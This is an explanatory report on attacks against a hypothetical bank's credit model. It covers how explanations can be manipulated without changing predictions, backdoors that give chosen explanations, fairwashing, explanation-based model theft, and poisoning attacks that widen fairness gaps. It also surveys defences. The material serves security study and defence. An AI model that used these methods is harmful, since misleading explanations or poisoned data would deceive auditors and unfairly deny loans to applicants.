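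### When an overload removes the explanation or the reviewer

The argument about availability is inferred rather than based on a documented case. It starts from the fact that explaining a decision can take far more computing than making it. Some popular attribution methods run the model repeatedly on altered versions of the input to see how the estimate changes. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a single request for an explanation can therefore trigger many model evaluations.

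Suppose the bank's tool needs 2,000 model runs for each attribution. An attacker who submits 50 draft applications a minute adds 50 runs a minute for predictions and 100,000 to explain them. The attribution service could fail while the credit model kept up easily. If the bank's software sends decisions without waiting for the attributions, applicants will receive refusals with no reasons.

An attacker could also overwhelm human review by submitting hundreds of applications designed to trigger the officers' document checks, until the queue was days long. If the agent releases unchecked files after a deadline, lending continues without the officers having a chance to intervene.

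Both outcomes depend on whether the bank set its software to hold every decision until the attribution and any required check are ready. If it did, the attacker causes delays but no unexplained or unreviewed loans. The order of events is also easier to establish than in the Map's integrity examples, because response times and queue lengths rise before any explanation or review goes missing. An integrity breach could also start the sequence. *BitHydra* describes flipping bits to make a language model use more computing power, which would use up the capacity that other services need.

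### Unfairness that nobody aimed at

An attacker who only wants a model to make mistakes may still hurt some groups more than others. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) gave an early account of why in *Fairness Through Robustness*. A classifier has a decision boundary, which for the bank is an estimate of 0.65, and people close to the boundary are easier to push across it. They compare two toy classifiers that both classify everyone correctly. With the first, an attacker with a fixed limit on changes to the input can flip the decisions for 70 per cent of one subgroup but only 30 per cent of the other. With the second, the same attacker can flip 30 per cent of each. Fairness measures based only on the original outputs would rate the two classifiers equally.

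They then looked for this difference in five image data sets, divided into 151 groups by class label and, where possible, by gender or race. For each group, they calculated the share of images that a model classified correctly and that lay more than a distance τ from the boundary, and compared groups across all values of τ. Exact distances are impractical to calculate for deep networks, so they estimated them with two standard attacks that search for the nearest altered image that changes the model's answer. Across five networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest of the images.

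In one data set, the networks' task was to predict age from images of faces. Images labelled "black" were less robust than the rest in every network, and images labelled "asian" were more robust. The attacks were designed to change the predicted age, without regard to race. Some age groups were robust in one network and fragile in another, which suggests that the inequality comes partly from the data and partly from the model. The experiment measured vulnerability but not how many people in each group would receive a worse decision.

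Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured how an attack affects decisions. They used 45,222 records from Adult Income, a standard data set, to train two kinds of model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Neither model was given the person's sex. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, and was designed only to increase the models' error. The results below are averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, and both gaps favour men.

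| Measure | Logistic regression, before | Logistic regression, under attack | Small neural network, before | Small neural network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 76.45 | 64.12 | 78.27 | 62.75 |
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 18.95 | 23.85 | 18.64 | 24.22 |
| Gap in share of high earners correctly identified (points) | 12.21 | 13.98 | 7.99 | 6.42 |

The demographic parity gap widened by about five points in one model and five and a half in the other, and it widened in every run. More than three-quarters of the gap under attack existed before the attack. The gap in the last row shows no clear pattern, since it grew in one model, shrank in the other, and varied by about five points between runs.

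It is unclear how far this result would apply to a real lender. The attack altered every record in the test set, whereas an applicant can usually alter only their own form, and changing one decision barely affects the gap between groups. The attack also did not alter the models, so it supports the view that attacks harm fairness indirectly, through a security breach, only if integrity includes accurate output. If integrity means only that the models have not been tampered with, no breach came before the unfairness.

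Chai and Wang's analysis helps explain why results like these are mixed. An attack on the credit model's accuracy lowers its estimates for people who would repay and raises them for people who would default. An attack designed to widen the gap between groups raises the estimates for everyone in the advantaged group and lowers them for everyone in the disadvantaged group. The two attacks push in the same direction for advantaged people who would default and disadvantaged people who would repay, and in opposite directions for everyone else. An attack on accuracy can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on which people are close to the decision boundary.

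Researchers have also found unequal vulnerability in other systems. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) studied models that compress and reconstruct images, and found that women's images were less robust than men's. Changing the settings made every subgroup more robust, but older women remained at a disadvantage. The number of images per subgroup explained only part of the difference. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found that the vulnerability of abusive-text classifiers varied by demographic group, although it had fewer than 30 adversarial examples for several groups.

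*FIDA* (2026) is better evidence for the indirect view because it involves a backdoor, which is a clear breach of integrity. Its triggers are facial features such as glasses, lip colour and facial hair, and its success varied across five race groups. Someone who happens to have one of these features could set off the backdoor without knowing it exists, and groups in which the feature is common would suffer most.

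### How explanations weaken security

The dependence also runs the other way, because explanations give attackers information. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, had already described how adversaries could use them against a model's privacy, integrity and availability. Oksuz and colleagues cover privacy in much more detail, in a review of 25 studies. Thirteen are about copying a model, nine about finding out whether someone's record was in the training data, and four about reconstructing private inputs. (One study covers two of these.)

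A simple case shows why copying can be so easy. Suppose a model calculates its score as

f(x) = w · x + b

where w contains the weight for each input. The gradient of f with respect to x is w itself, so a service that offers gradients as explanations reveals every input's weight in its first answer. More complex models take longer. One attack in the review used counterfactual explanations, which show a similar input that would have received a different decision. After 1,000 queries to a model trained on Adult Income, the attacker's copy agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time.

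Attacks that try to identify whose records were in a model's training data vary widely in success. On a data set of home-equity credit applications, one attack correctly identified 5.13 per cent of the people whose records were in the training data, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of those whose records were not. On some other data sets, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing.

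An explanation can also reveal information about the person it was written for. In one study, attackers sent their own inputs to commercial services, learned how the attributions related to those inputs, and then reconstructed another customer's data from that customer's attributions. If someone intercepted the bank's letter to a refused applicant, the scores for debts and income might let them estimate the actual amounts. In another study, attackers inferred people's race or sex from explanations, even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs were correlated with it.

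Not all of this leakage is due to the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right comparison is between the same attacker with and without them:

Δ = M(with explanations) − M(without explanations)

M is any measure of the attack's success, and everything else should stay the same. Many of the studies also changed the attack method or the number of queries, so their headline figures may overstate what the explanations contributed. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe.

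Even so, the leakage complicates the idea that a security breach comes first. A broker could use the bank's attributions to build a copy of the credit model, then use the copy's gradients to plan an attack on the original model's fairness. The bank would lose confidentiality because its explanations worked as intended.

Fairness can affect security too. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that developers sometimes reduce bias by giving under-represented groups more influence in training, which can make members of those groups more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Leaving the bias in place is also risky. In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), researchers exploit a model's existing demographic biases without needing access to its training data or weights.

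## Can an attacker change a model's explanation but leave its prediction alone?

A loan broker might keep adjusting a draft application until the attribution looks harmless. Unlike an intruder who swaps the bank's reference data, the broker leaves no altered file for a careful check to find. If this works on real models, explanations can fail while every file is intact and the predictions are still good, so the indirect view needs at least one exception. Researchers have tried versions of the attack since 2017, mostly on image classifiers.

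### The condition, and an example with two inputs

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and reduced this kind of attack to a short condition. Let f be the model and g(f, x) the explanation of its output for an input x. The attacker makes a small change that turns x into x′, such that

f(x′) ≈ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x)

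The output stays about the same, but the explanation becomes visibly different. (With an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker wants f(x′) ≠ f(x).)

Suppose a model takes two numbers and returns the larger one, so f = max(x₁, x₂). A common way to explain an output is to give its gradient.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | (1, 0) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) |

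Between the two rows, each input changes by only 0.01 and the output stays the same, but the explanation switches from attributing the output entirely to x₁ to attributing it entirely to x₂. Both gradients are correct because a small change affects the output only if it is made to the larger input, which is x₁ in the first row and x₂ in the second.

The graph of max(x₁, x₂) is two sloping planes that meet in a fold along the line x₁ = x₂. A small step across the fold barely changes the function's value, but it changes the direction of the slope. Deep networks have many such folds, often because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The example is itself a network with one ReLU unit, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A large network has so many units that there is usually a fold close to any given image.

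Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, worked out how far an explanation can move. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the output alone, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. For a network with smooth units, and with every gradient scaled to length 1, they proved that

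‖g(f, x′) − g(f, x)‖ ≤ |λ| · d

where d is the distance between the two inputs, measured along the surface, and λ is the sharpest curvature in the area. If the surface is nearly flat, a short move can't change the explanation much. At a ReLU fold the curvature is infinite, so the bound rules nothing out. The distance matters too, because two images that look almost identical can be far apart along a crumpled surface.

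### The first experiments on images

According to Baniecki and Biecek, the first attack of this kind came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They used 512 photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In their main examples, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changed the explanation. From the steps that left the predicted label unchanged, it kept the one with the most altered explanation.

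They attacked gradient explanations and two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the input with a neutral reference such as an average image. The attack worked on all three, although integrated gradients resisted it best. In one example, it moved the focus of the explanation from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

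Even random noise of the same size left, on average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, but the result for noise shows how sensitive this measure is. Noise changed the ranking of individual pixels without substantially changing the overall shape of the map, so a person might hardly notice. People would most notice the attack designed to shift the centre of the highlighted area.

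Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked explanations that list the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. Their network distinguished roses from sunflowers with 97.5 per cent accuracy. When they changed a test image's colour values by at most 8, on average only two of its five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further by choosing the new explanation in advance. Their attack searched for an image x′ that minimised

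‖g(f, x′) − target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term of the loss function moves the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output from changing, and γ sets the balance between the two. The attack gave a photograph of a dog the explanation for a photograph of a cat. In another example, the highlighted pixels in the explanation spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

They ran the attack on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, using the VGG-16 network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. They set no fixed limit on the change to each image, but afterwards compared the images on three similarity measures and described the changes as hardly perceptible. Results were comparable on three other networks and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images.

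These experiments clearly answer two of the three questions that decide whether an attack is direct. The researchers targeted the explanation, and predictions stayed within any reasonable specification. The answer to the third question, about access, depends on the model. Both attacks follow gradients, so the attacker needs the weights. Anyone can download VGG-16 and SqueezeNet, but the bank's credit model is private, so an attacker would first have to breach confidentiality by stealing its weights.

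### An attack that uses only the system's answers

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the need for the weights. Their attack uses only the model's predictions and explanations. Suppose a model classifies a photograph as a dog and its second choice is a cat. The attacker looks through photographs of cats for the one that the model classifies as a cat with the most confidence, and asks for an explanation of that photograph. The attacker then takes the points that the explanation marks as most important and blends them faintly into the picture of the dog:

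x′ = (1 − α)x + αc

Here x is the dog, c is the cat, and α is the blend strength, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. All other points stay the same. Blending takes one step, although finding a suitable cat takes extra queries.

Pesce and colleagues tested two networks on ImageNet. ResNet-18 is a conventional image network, and ViT-B16 is a transformer, the type of network also used in large language models. They measured the total change in the explanation as a percentage of the original explanation's total size, so this can exceed 100 per cent. The results below are for α = 0.06 with the top 10 per cent of the cat's positive points. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references.

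| Network and explanation method | Change in explanation, attack (%) | Change in explanation, random noise (%) | Change in confidence, attack (points) | Change in confidence, random noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61.3 | 52.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 75.4 | 40.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3 | 56.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

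On ViT-B16, the attack changed explanations nearly twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, the advantage was small and disappeared when the attack used fewer points. With the top 1 per cent and DeepLIFT SHAP, the attack changed the explanation by 17.8 per cent and noise changed it by 21.8 per cent. Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method is significantly better than noise at equal strength is therefore true for ViT-B16 but not for every ResNet-18 setting. The attack also altered the images and the model's confidence more than noise did. Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' method, it doesn't let the attacker choose the new explanation.

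Even so, the ViT-B16 result is good evidence of a direct attack in the strong sense. The attacker sees only what the system shows its users, changes only their own input, and moves the model's confidence by about two points. Baniecki and Biecek had already listed two other black-box attacks on image explanations, both of which search by trial and error.

### From photographs to loan forms

The bank's online tool gives brokers an estimate and an attribution for each draft, the two outputs that Pesce and colleagues' attack requires. But a loan form has far less room for a hidden change than a photograph does.

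Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis gives a rough idea of how much easier an explanation is to change when a model has more inputs. They consider a simple model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x, and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. If the attacker can change every input by up to ε, the largest possible relative change in an importance score is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of equal size and a total (Euclidean) length of 1, that sum is √d, where d is the number of inputs. It is 387 for an ImageNet picture with about 150,000 colour values and about 4.5 for a form with 20 entries. The comparison is only a guide, because in this simple model all the scores rise or fall in proportion, so their ranking stays the same. In the experiments, though, explanations of the small CIFAR-10 images were also harder to change than those of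 ImageNet photographs.

Baniecki and Biecek's main table shows that researchers had barely tested the broker's situation. It lists 23 attacks on explanations, nine of which alter only the input, though Dombrowski and colleagues point out that one of the nine also requires changing the network's bias parameters. Seven of the nine target image classifiers, one targets text classifiers, and one targets models that process security data such as PDF and Android files. All five attacks in the table that use credit data alter the model.

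There is some evidence that explanations of tabular data are unstable. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which tiny changes to an input drastically changed the explanations from LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution tools. That makes the broker's attack plausible, but it doesn't show that a broker could find a suitable change among the few entries they can honestly adjust.

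### Attacks that alter the model

An attacker who can alter the model has much more freedom. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built backdoors that produce a chosen explanation for any image with a small sticker in it. They started with a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 91.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further on a mixture of clean and stickered images. The training minimised

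(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (difference from the desired explanation)

For a clean image, the desired explanation was whatever the original network gave. For a stickered image, it was a plain square.

The attack does not always leave predictions alone. On stickered images, accuracy was about 89 per cent for two of the three explanation methods, but for gradient explanations it fell to 81.6 per cent with one measure of difference and 87.1 per cent with another. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 90.9 and 91.8 per cent, so a bank that tested only on clean data would see almost nothing wrong.

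Noppel and colleagues then changed the prediction as well. In one version, which they call a red herring, the sticker makes the network predict "automobile" and produces a misleading explanation. The sticker forced that prediction at least 99.6 per cent of the time. In another version, the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. A credit model with a red-herring backdoor could approve everyone who enters a certain employer's name, while its explanations attribute each approval to income.

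All of this requires control of the training process or the ability to replace the model. An outsider therefore has to breach narrow integrity first, which makes the attack indirect. The same is true if the outsider poisons the training data or retrains the model.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why control of the model is so powerful. Real data usually occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. The paper proves that someone can choose a function's slopes at right angles to that surface without changing its values on the surface. Suppose the bank's form records salary twice, as x₁ and x₂, which always match. Tests on real applicants could not tell the model f = x₁ from the model f = x₂, because both give every applicant the same score, but their gradient explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

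These attacks are indirect except when the provider carries them out, since a provider is authorised to design its own model. Slack and colleagues built a model that decided purely by race on real criminal-justice records but used an irrelevant feature on the artificial inputs that LIME generates. LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first every time.

### Is a fragile explanation a false one?

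Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to saying that these attacks corrupt explanations. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, so after the attacker changes the input, it correctly gives the sensitivity at the new one. If the two gradients are very different, that is because the network behaves differently at two nearly identical points. On this view, the attacks show that the model is fragile, not that the explanation method is faulty.

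The function max(x₁, x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at the point (1.01, 1.00). This is exactly right for changes smaller than 0.01, but few people want to know about changes that small. Raising x₁ by 0.05 raises the output by 0.05, and raising x₂ by 0.05 instead raises it by 0.04. The two inputs matter almost equally on any scale a loan applicant would care about, yet an explanation based on the gradient gives x₂ a score of zero. The explanation is technically correct but misleading, and an attacker can choose which input it misleads people about.

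A result from Dombrowski and colleagues also counts against the objection. When they smoothed the network's folds and explained the manipulated images again, they recovered the original explanations. This suggests that over a slightly wider area the network treats the original and altered images in much the same way, and that the manipulated explanation reflects a local quirk. The result isn't conclusive, because the smoothed network differs slightly from the one that made the prediction.

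The image experiments compare explanations before and after the attack, or with the attacker's target, but they don't independently measure which parts of the altered image the network relied on. They therefore show that an attacker can change an explanation without changing the prediction, but whether the new explanation is false remains a matter of argument. The argument that it is false seems good enough for most purposes, because a loan officer who reads "debts: −0.03" will not take it as a statement about changes of a few pence.

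### If an explanation is an output, has integrity failed?

Under Kato and colleagues' broad definition of integrity, a manipulated attribution is itself the breach, as in the broker's case. These attacks are therefore neither direct nor indirect, and no separate integrity check would have caught the problem earlier.

It is also hard to say what the expected explanation is. A bank can eventually compare a predicted repayment with what the borrower did, but it has no similar record to check an explanation against. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, had to assume that a true explanation exists in order to analyse errors. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, do not treat the original explanation as correct, because it may contain noise, and require only that explanations be stable. An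 organisation that wants to check broad integrity would have to settle for something similar, such as a rule that harmless changes to an application must not reorder the main reasons.

Checking a model's predictions won't reveal an attack that changes only its explanations. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) includes the case of a model that correctly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong reason. The applicant then fixes the wrong thing and is no closer to a loan. The case would still count as a success in any test of accuracy because the rejection was correct.

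Vadillo and colleagues also consider the user's expertise. An expert would probably notice an explanation that highlights a cloud instead of a truck, so an attacker would need a more ambiguous one, such as one that highlights a second object that could plausibly have mattered. Where users have no expertise, they expect any kind of attack to work, and they say this may be the case in banking because the criteria are secret. A user study that Baniecki and Biecek describe offers some support. In 3,500 answers, 140 people judged whether a model had correctly classified the sentiment of film reviews, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. The researchers made those explanations artificially, so the study doesn't show how easily an attacker could produce them.

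### Attacks tuned to one explanation method

Most of these attacks optimise against one explanation method, and the changes often don't carry over to others. Rieger and Hansen altered 100 images to manipulate one method, guided backpropagation, and then explained the same images with another, layer-wise relevance propagation. The second method's explanations usually moved much less towards the attacker's target.

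The max function gives an extreme case. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are computed by adding the inputs one at a time, recording how much each one raises the output, and averaging over every possible order. Suppose both inputs start at zero and end at (1.01, 1.00). If x₁ comes first, it adds 1.01 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1.00 and x₁ adds 0.01. The averages are 0.51 for x₁ and 0.50 for x₂. At (1.00, 1.01) they are 0.50 and 0.51, so the small change that reversed the gradient explanation barely affects the Shapley values.

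This gives a defender some protection but doesn't remove the threat. The bank uses one attribution tool and shows its results to brokers, so a broker can tune an attack to that tool. The 109.3 per cent change on ViT-B16 was to DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, so a method isn't safe just because it belongs to that family. Rieger and Hansen note that when attackers can alter a network's weights, their attacks generalise across explanation methods.

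### Smoothing, averaging and regularised training

Some proposed defences change how the system produces explanations, and others change the network. Baniecki and Biecek describe the choice between them as an open debate. It follows from the disagreement about whether the network or the explanation method makes explanations fragile, because if the cause is the network, a better explanation method only hides the problem.

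Dombrowski and colleagues' defence is to smooth the folds when computing the explanation. They replace each ReLU unit with

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

which looks like ReLU with a rounded corner, and is rounder for smaller β. They found that a β of about 1 works well. With β = 1, the max function's explanation at (1.01, 1.00) is (0.502, 0.498), and at (1.00, 1.01) it is (0.498, 0.502), so the reversal almost disappears. Their method was also substantially harder to manipulate when they attacked it directly. It was about as robust as SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, but needed one run through the network instead of 10 to 50.

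The drawback of smoothing is that the explanation describes a slightly different model. At (1.01, 1.00), the smoothed max function returns 1.70, while the ordinary max function returns 1.01. Rieger and Hansen consider this highly undesirable, because the bank would make decisions with one network and explain them with another.

They propose averaging several explanation methods instead. For each image, if E₁ to E_J are the explanations from J methods, Ē is their average and Ê is the true explanation, then

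average of ‖Eⱼ − Ê‖² = ‖Ē − Ê‖² + average of ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The last term is never negative, so the averaged explanation is at least as accurate as the methods are on average. Suppose the true score for debts is −0.15 and two methods give −0.13 and −0.19. Their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0016, with a mean of 0.0010. The average score is −0.16, and its squared error is 0.0001. Averaging offers no guarantee against an attacker, who may push all the methods the same way.

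Rieger and Hansen tested an attacker who knew the network's weights and exactly how three explanation methods were averaged. They measured how much closer the attack brought the explanation to the attacker's target. The correlation with the target rose by 0.74 to 0.82 for individual methods and by 0.54 for the average. The overlap between the most important tenth of pixels in the explanation and in the target rose by 0.40 to 0.49 for individual methods and by 0.24 for the average. On a third measure, squared error, the average did only slightly better than the best single method. Rieger and Hansen call the averaged explanation robust, but the attack still worked against it, though less strongly.

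Tang and colleagues change the network through extra training. They move each training image a short way in the direction of its explanation, then sideways, at right angles to that direction. They train the new network to give the same output after the sideways step as the original network gave before it. If sideways steps don't change the output, the slope must keep pointing in the same direction, so the explanation is stable. This takes far less computing than calculating the curvature directly.

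They tested the new training on grey pictures of clothing, against a baseline network that already had smooth units. Under the largest attack that tried to hide important pixels, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after was 0.69 with the training and 0.54 without it, and the share of the most important pixels that survived was 0.70 and 0.48 respectively. The network's accuracy was 87.0 per cent at that setting and 88.4 per cent at the mildest one. On handwritten digits, accuracy barely changed, and the training helped in all but one comparison. Both data sets are easy, with images of 28 by 28 pixels, yet the attack on the clothing pictures removed almost a third of the most important pixels even with the new training.

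For the bank, the more promising defences may be recent ones that certify an explanation by proving that no input within a set range can produce an adversarial explanation. Baniecki and Biecek list one that its developers tested on credit data. Such a certificate would protect against the broker's small variations, as long as the range covers the changes a broker could justify. It would not help against a dishonest provider, whose explanation can be stable and still hide the postcode. Baniecki and Biecek also found in their survey that existing defences did not clearly address backdoors or data poisoning.

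### Explanations of language models, and explanations by concept

There is much less evidence for language models. Baniecki and Biecek's table lists only one attack on their explanations. It changes explanations from LIME and integrated gradients by altering the input text, without access to the model's weights. It was tested on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using film reviews and news articles. Both models are far smaller and older than those behind current agents, and in these tests they only assigned labels. The bank's agent explains in prose why it sent a file back, and an experiment on word scores doesn't show how easily an attacker could change that explanation.

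The condition is also harder to meet with text. Changes to an image can be too small to see, but even a one-word change to a letter is visible and may alter its meaning. If the explanation changes to reflect the new meaning, that is not an error.

Other explanations use concepts instead of individual inputs, for example by measuring how much the presence of stripes affects a prediction of "zebra". Someone has to supply pictures of stripes to define the concept, and an attacker can target those pictures too. Baniecki and Biecek's table lists one attack on such explanations, a form of data poisoning tested on image networks. If the attacker has to slip altered pictures into the bank's own collection, narrow integrity fails first and the attack is indirect. If the bank gathers its examples from public sources, the attacker may only have to publish some pictures. The survey found no defence that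 clearly addressed attacks on concept explanations or attacks specific to language.

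## Can an attacker make outputs unfair without lowering accuracy?

Unlike an attack on explanations, an attack on fairness has to change the model's decisions about some people. Overall accuracy can still stay the same if the attack corrects as many errors as it causes.

### Two measures of unfairness, and an example

The demographic parity gap compares the approval rates of whole groups. The equal opportunity gap compares approval rates only among people who qualify, which for the bank means applicants who would repay. For groups A and B:

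demographic parity gap = |P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)|

equal opportunity gap = |P(approved | A, creditworthy) − P(approved | B, creditworthy)|

P(approved | A) is the share of group A that the bank approves, and the outer bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A stricter measure, equalised odds, also compares approval rates among people who would default, and takes the larger of the two differences. (Researchers use the abbreviation EOD for both equal opportunity and equalised odds, so it is easy to misread their tables.)

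Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, half of them creditworthy. Before the attack, the credit model makes 50 errors in each group, wrongly approving 25 people and wrongly refusing 25. After the attack, all 50 errors in group A are approvals and all 50 in group B are refusals.

| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy and approved | 225 | 250 | 225 | 200 |
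| Creditworthy but refused | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Not creditworthy and refused | 225 | 200 | 225 | 250 |
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Approval rate (%) | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Approval rate among the creditworthy (%) | 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Both gaps rose from zero to 20 percentage points. The attack changed 100 of the 1,000 decisions, making 50 correct ones wrong and 50 wrong ones correct. A bank that monitored only accuracy would not notice the change, even if it measured accuracy separately for each group.

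Accuracy limits how unfair an attacker can make the outputs. A group's approval rate equals the share who are creditworthy, plus the share wrongly approved, minus the share wrongly refused. If half of each group is creditworthy and the model is wrong about 10 per cent of each, the approval rates must lie between 40 and 60 per cent, so the attack in the example produced the largest gap possible at that accuracy. If the bank's specification required only 85 per cent accuracy, the gap could reach 30 points. With a model that was right 99 per cent of the time, it could reach only two. Attackers can therefore create the largest gaps where outcomes are hard to predict.

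### How fairness poisoning works

An ordinary poisoning attack chooses training data that will make the model as inaccurate as possible. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, added a fairness term to the attacker's objective:

attacker's objective = accuracy loss + λ · fairness loss

fairness loss = average of (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

The attacker tries to maximize the objective, and λ sets how much the fairness loss counts. For each person i, zᵢ is 1 for a member of group A and 0 for a member of group B, and z̄ is the average of these values. d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, and is positive on the approval side. If the groups are the same size, the fairness loss is a quarter of group A's average distance minus group B's. It grows as the model moves group A towards approval and group B towards refusal.

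The attack starts with two records from the training data, a favourable one from group A and an unfavourable one from group B, and makes many copies of each. It trains the model on the clean data and the copies, then estimates how small changes to the copies would affect the attacker's objective. It makes the change that best serves that objective, moves any copy that looks like an outlier back into the normal range, and repeats the process.

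Mehrabi and colleagues' second method, the anchoring attack, is simpler and doesn't need gradients. Suppose the bank's data include someone from group A who had large debts and defaulted. The attacker plants many group A records with almost the same figures, all marked as repaid. The attacker also plants group B records that resemble a reliable group B borrower's but are marked as defaults. The trained model then approves more group A applicants who resemble the first borrower and refuses more group B applicants who resemble the second.

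They suggest that someone might carry out such an attack to discredit a government model by making it look unfair, or to profit from biased decisions on credit or loans.

### The first experiments

Mehrabi and colleagues tested both methods on three data sets, using sex to define the groups. The data sets covered German credit records, whether defendants in a Florida county reoffended (COMPAS), and whether people had ever used cocaine. They planted up to one record for every clean one. The attack with the fairness term damaged fairness the most, while an older attack aimed only at accuracy damaged it little. This is evidence that fairness can be targeted separately from accuracy, and that deliberate attacks on fairness harm it more than attacks that affect it only as a side effect.

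Anchoring usually lowered accuracy less. *Adversarial Bias* (November 2025) reports a rerun of that attack with as many planted records as clean ones. The researchers generated 100 candidate sets of planted records and used one. When they chose the set that best preserved accuracy, a logistic regression model trained on COMPAS lost 0.3 points of accuracy and its demographic parity gap widened by 15.5 points. When they chose the set that caused the most unfairness, the same kind of model lost 13.4 points of accuracy and the gap widened by 60.8 points.

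The first of those results is close to the bank example, but it was unusual. Across three data sets and four kinds of model, the version of the attack meant to preserve accuracy widened the gap in only five of twelve combinations. In the other four of those five, the model lost between three and seven points of accuracy. On the German credit data, the gap narrowed in every model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) attacked models that were supposed to be fair, most of them trained to keep unfairness within a chosen limit. They used the COMPAS dataset, grouped by race, and Adult Income, grouped by sex. They added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones and tried three methods: choosing which existing records to add, reversing the outcomes in some of them, and changing one yes-or-no entry in each.

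Most versions of the attack lowered accuracy. The exception was the version that changed entries to harm only fairness, when training limited the demographic parity gap. On COMPAS, across four levels of strictness for that limit, the gap widened by 5.0 to 7.6 points, while accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +2.3 points. At one of the stricter levels, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 81.6 per cent while the gap grew from 10.7 to 18.3 points.

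An attack can improve accuracy, probably because a fairness constraint often lowers a model's accuracy and an attack that undermines the constraint can restore it. An organisation that judged each new version of a model by accuracy alone might then prefer the poisoned one.

The accuracy figures are inflated because Van and colleagues took their test cases from the 60 per cent of records that were easiest for a first model to classify. The same attack also failed against a different kind of fair model, which adjusts its decisions after training. That model's fairness gap shrank from 4.6 to 3.1 points.

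### Stronger attacks cost more accuracy

*Adversarial Bias* also introduces its own attack, which damages fairness far more. The attacker's target is a model that approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Such a model has a demographic parity gap and an equalised odds gap of 100 points each.

The paper proves that enough planted records will have this effect on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. The attacker adds members of group A with good outcomes and members of group B with bad ones, keeps the total numbers of good and bad outcomes equal, and makes the other inputs uninformative. As more of these records are added, group membership eventually outweighs everything else in the model's predictions.

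In practice, the attack works with fewer records. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds people for whom its decision does not match their group, adds copies of their records with the matching outcome, and retrains the substitute. With as many planted records as clean ones, the demographic parity gap widened by 11.4 to 78.7 points across the twelve combinations.

The paper's abstract describes the loss of accuracy as similar to that from earlier attacks or only slightly worse, but its results show losses of 4.4 to 41.9 points. Large losses are unavoidable when the attack comes close to its goal. If the bank approved all of group A and refused all of group B, its decisions would be correct for half the applicants. The same rule, applied to men and women in COMPAS, would be correct about 51 per cent of the time. The attack is good evidence that poisoning can make a model extremely unfair,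 but not that it can do so while leaving the model usable.

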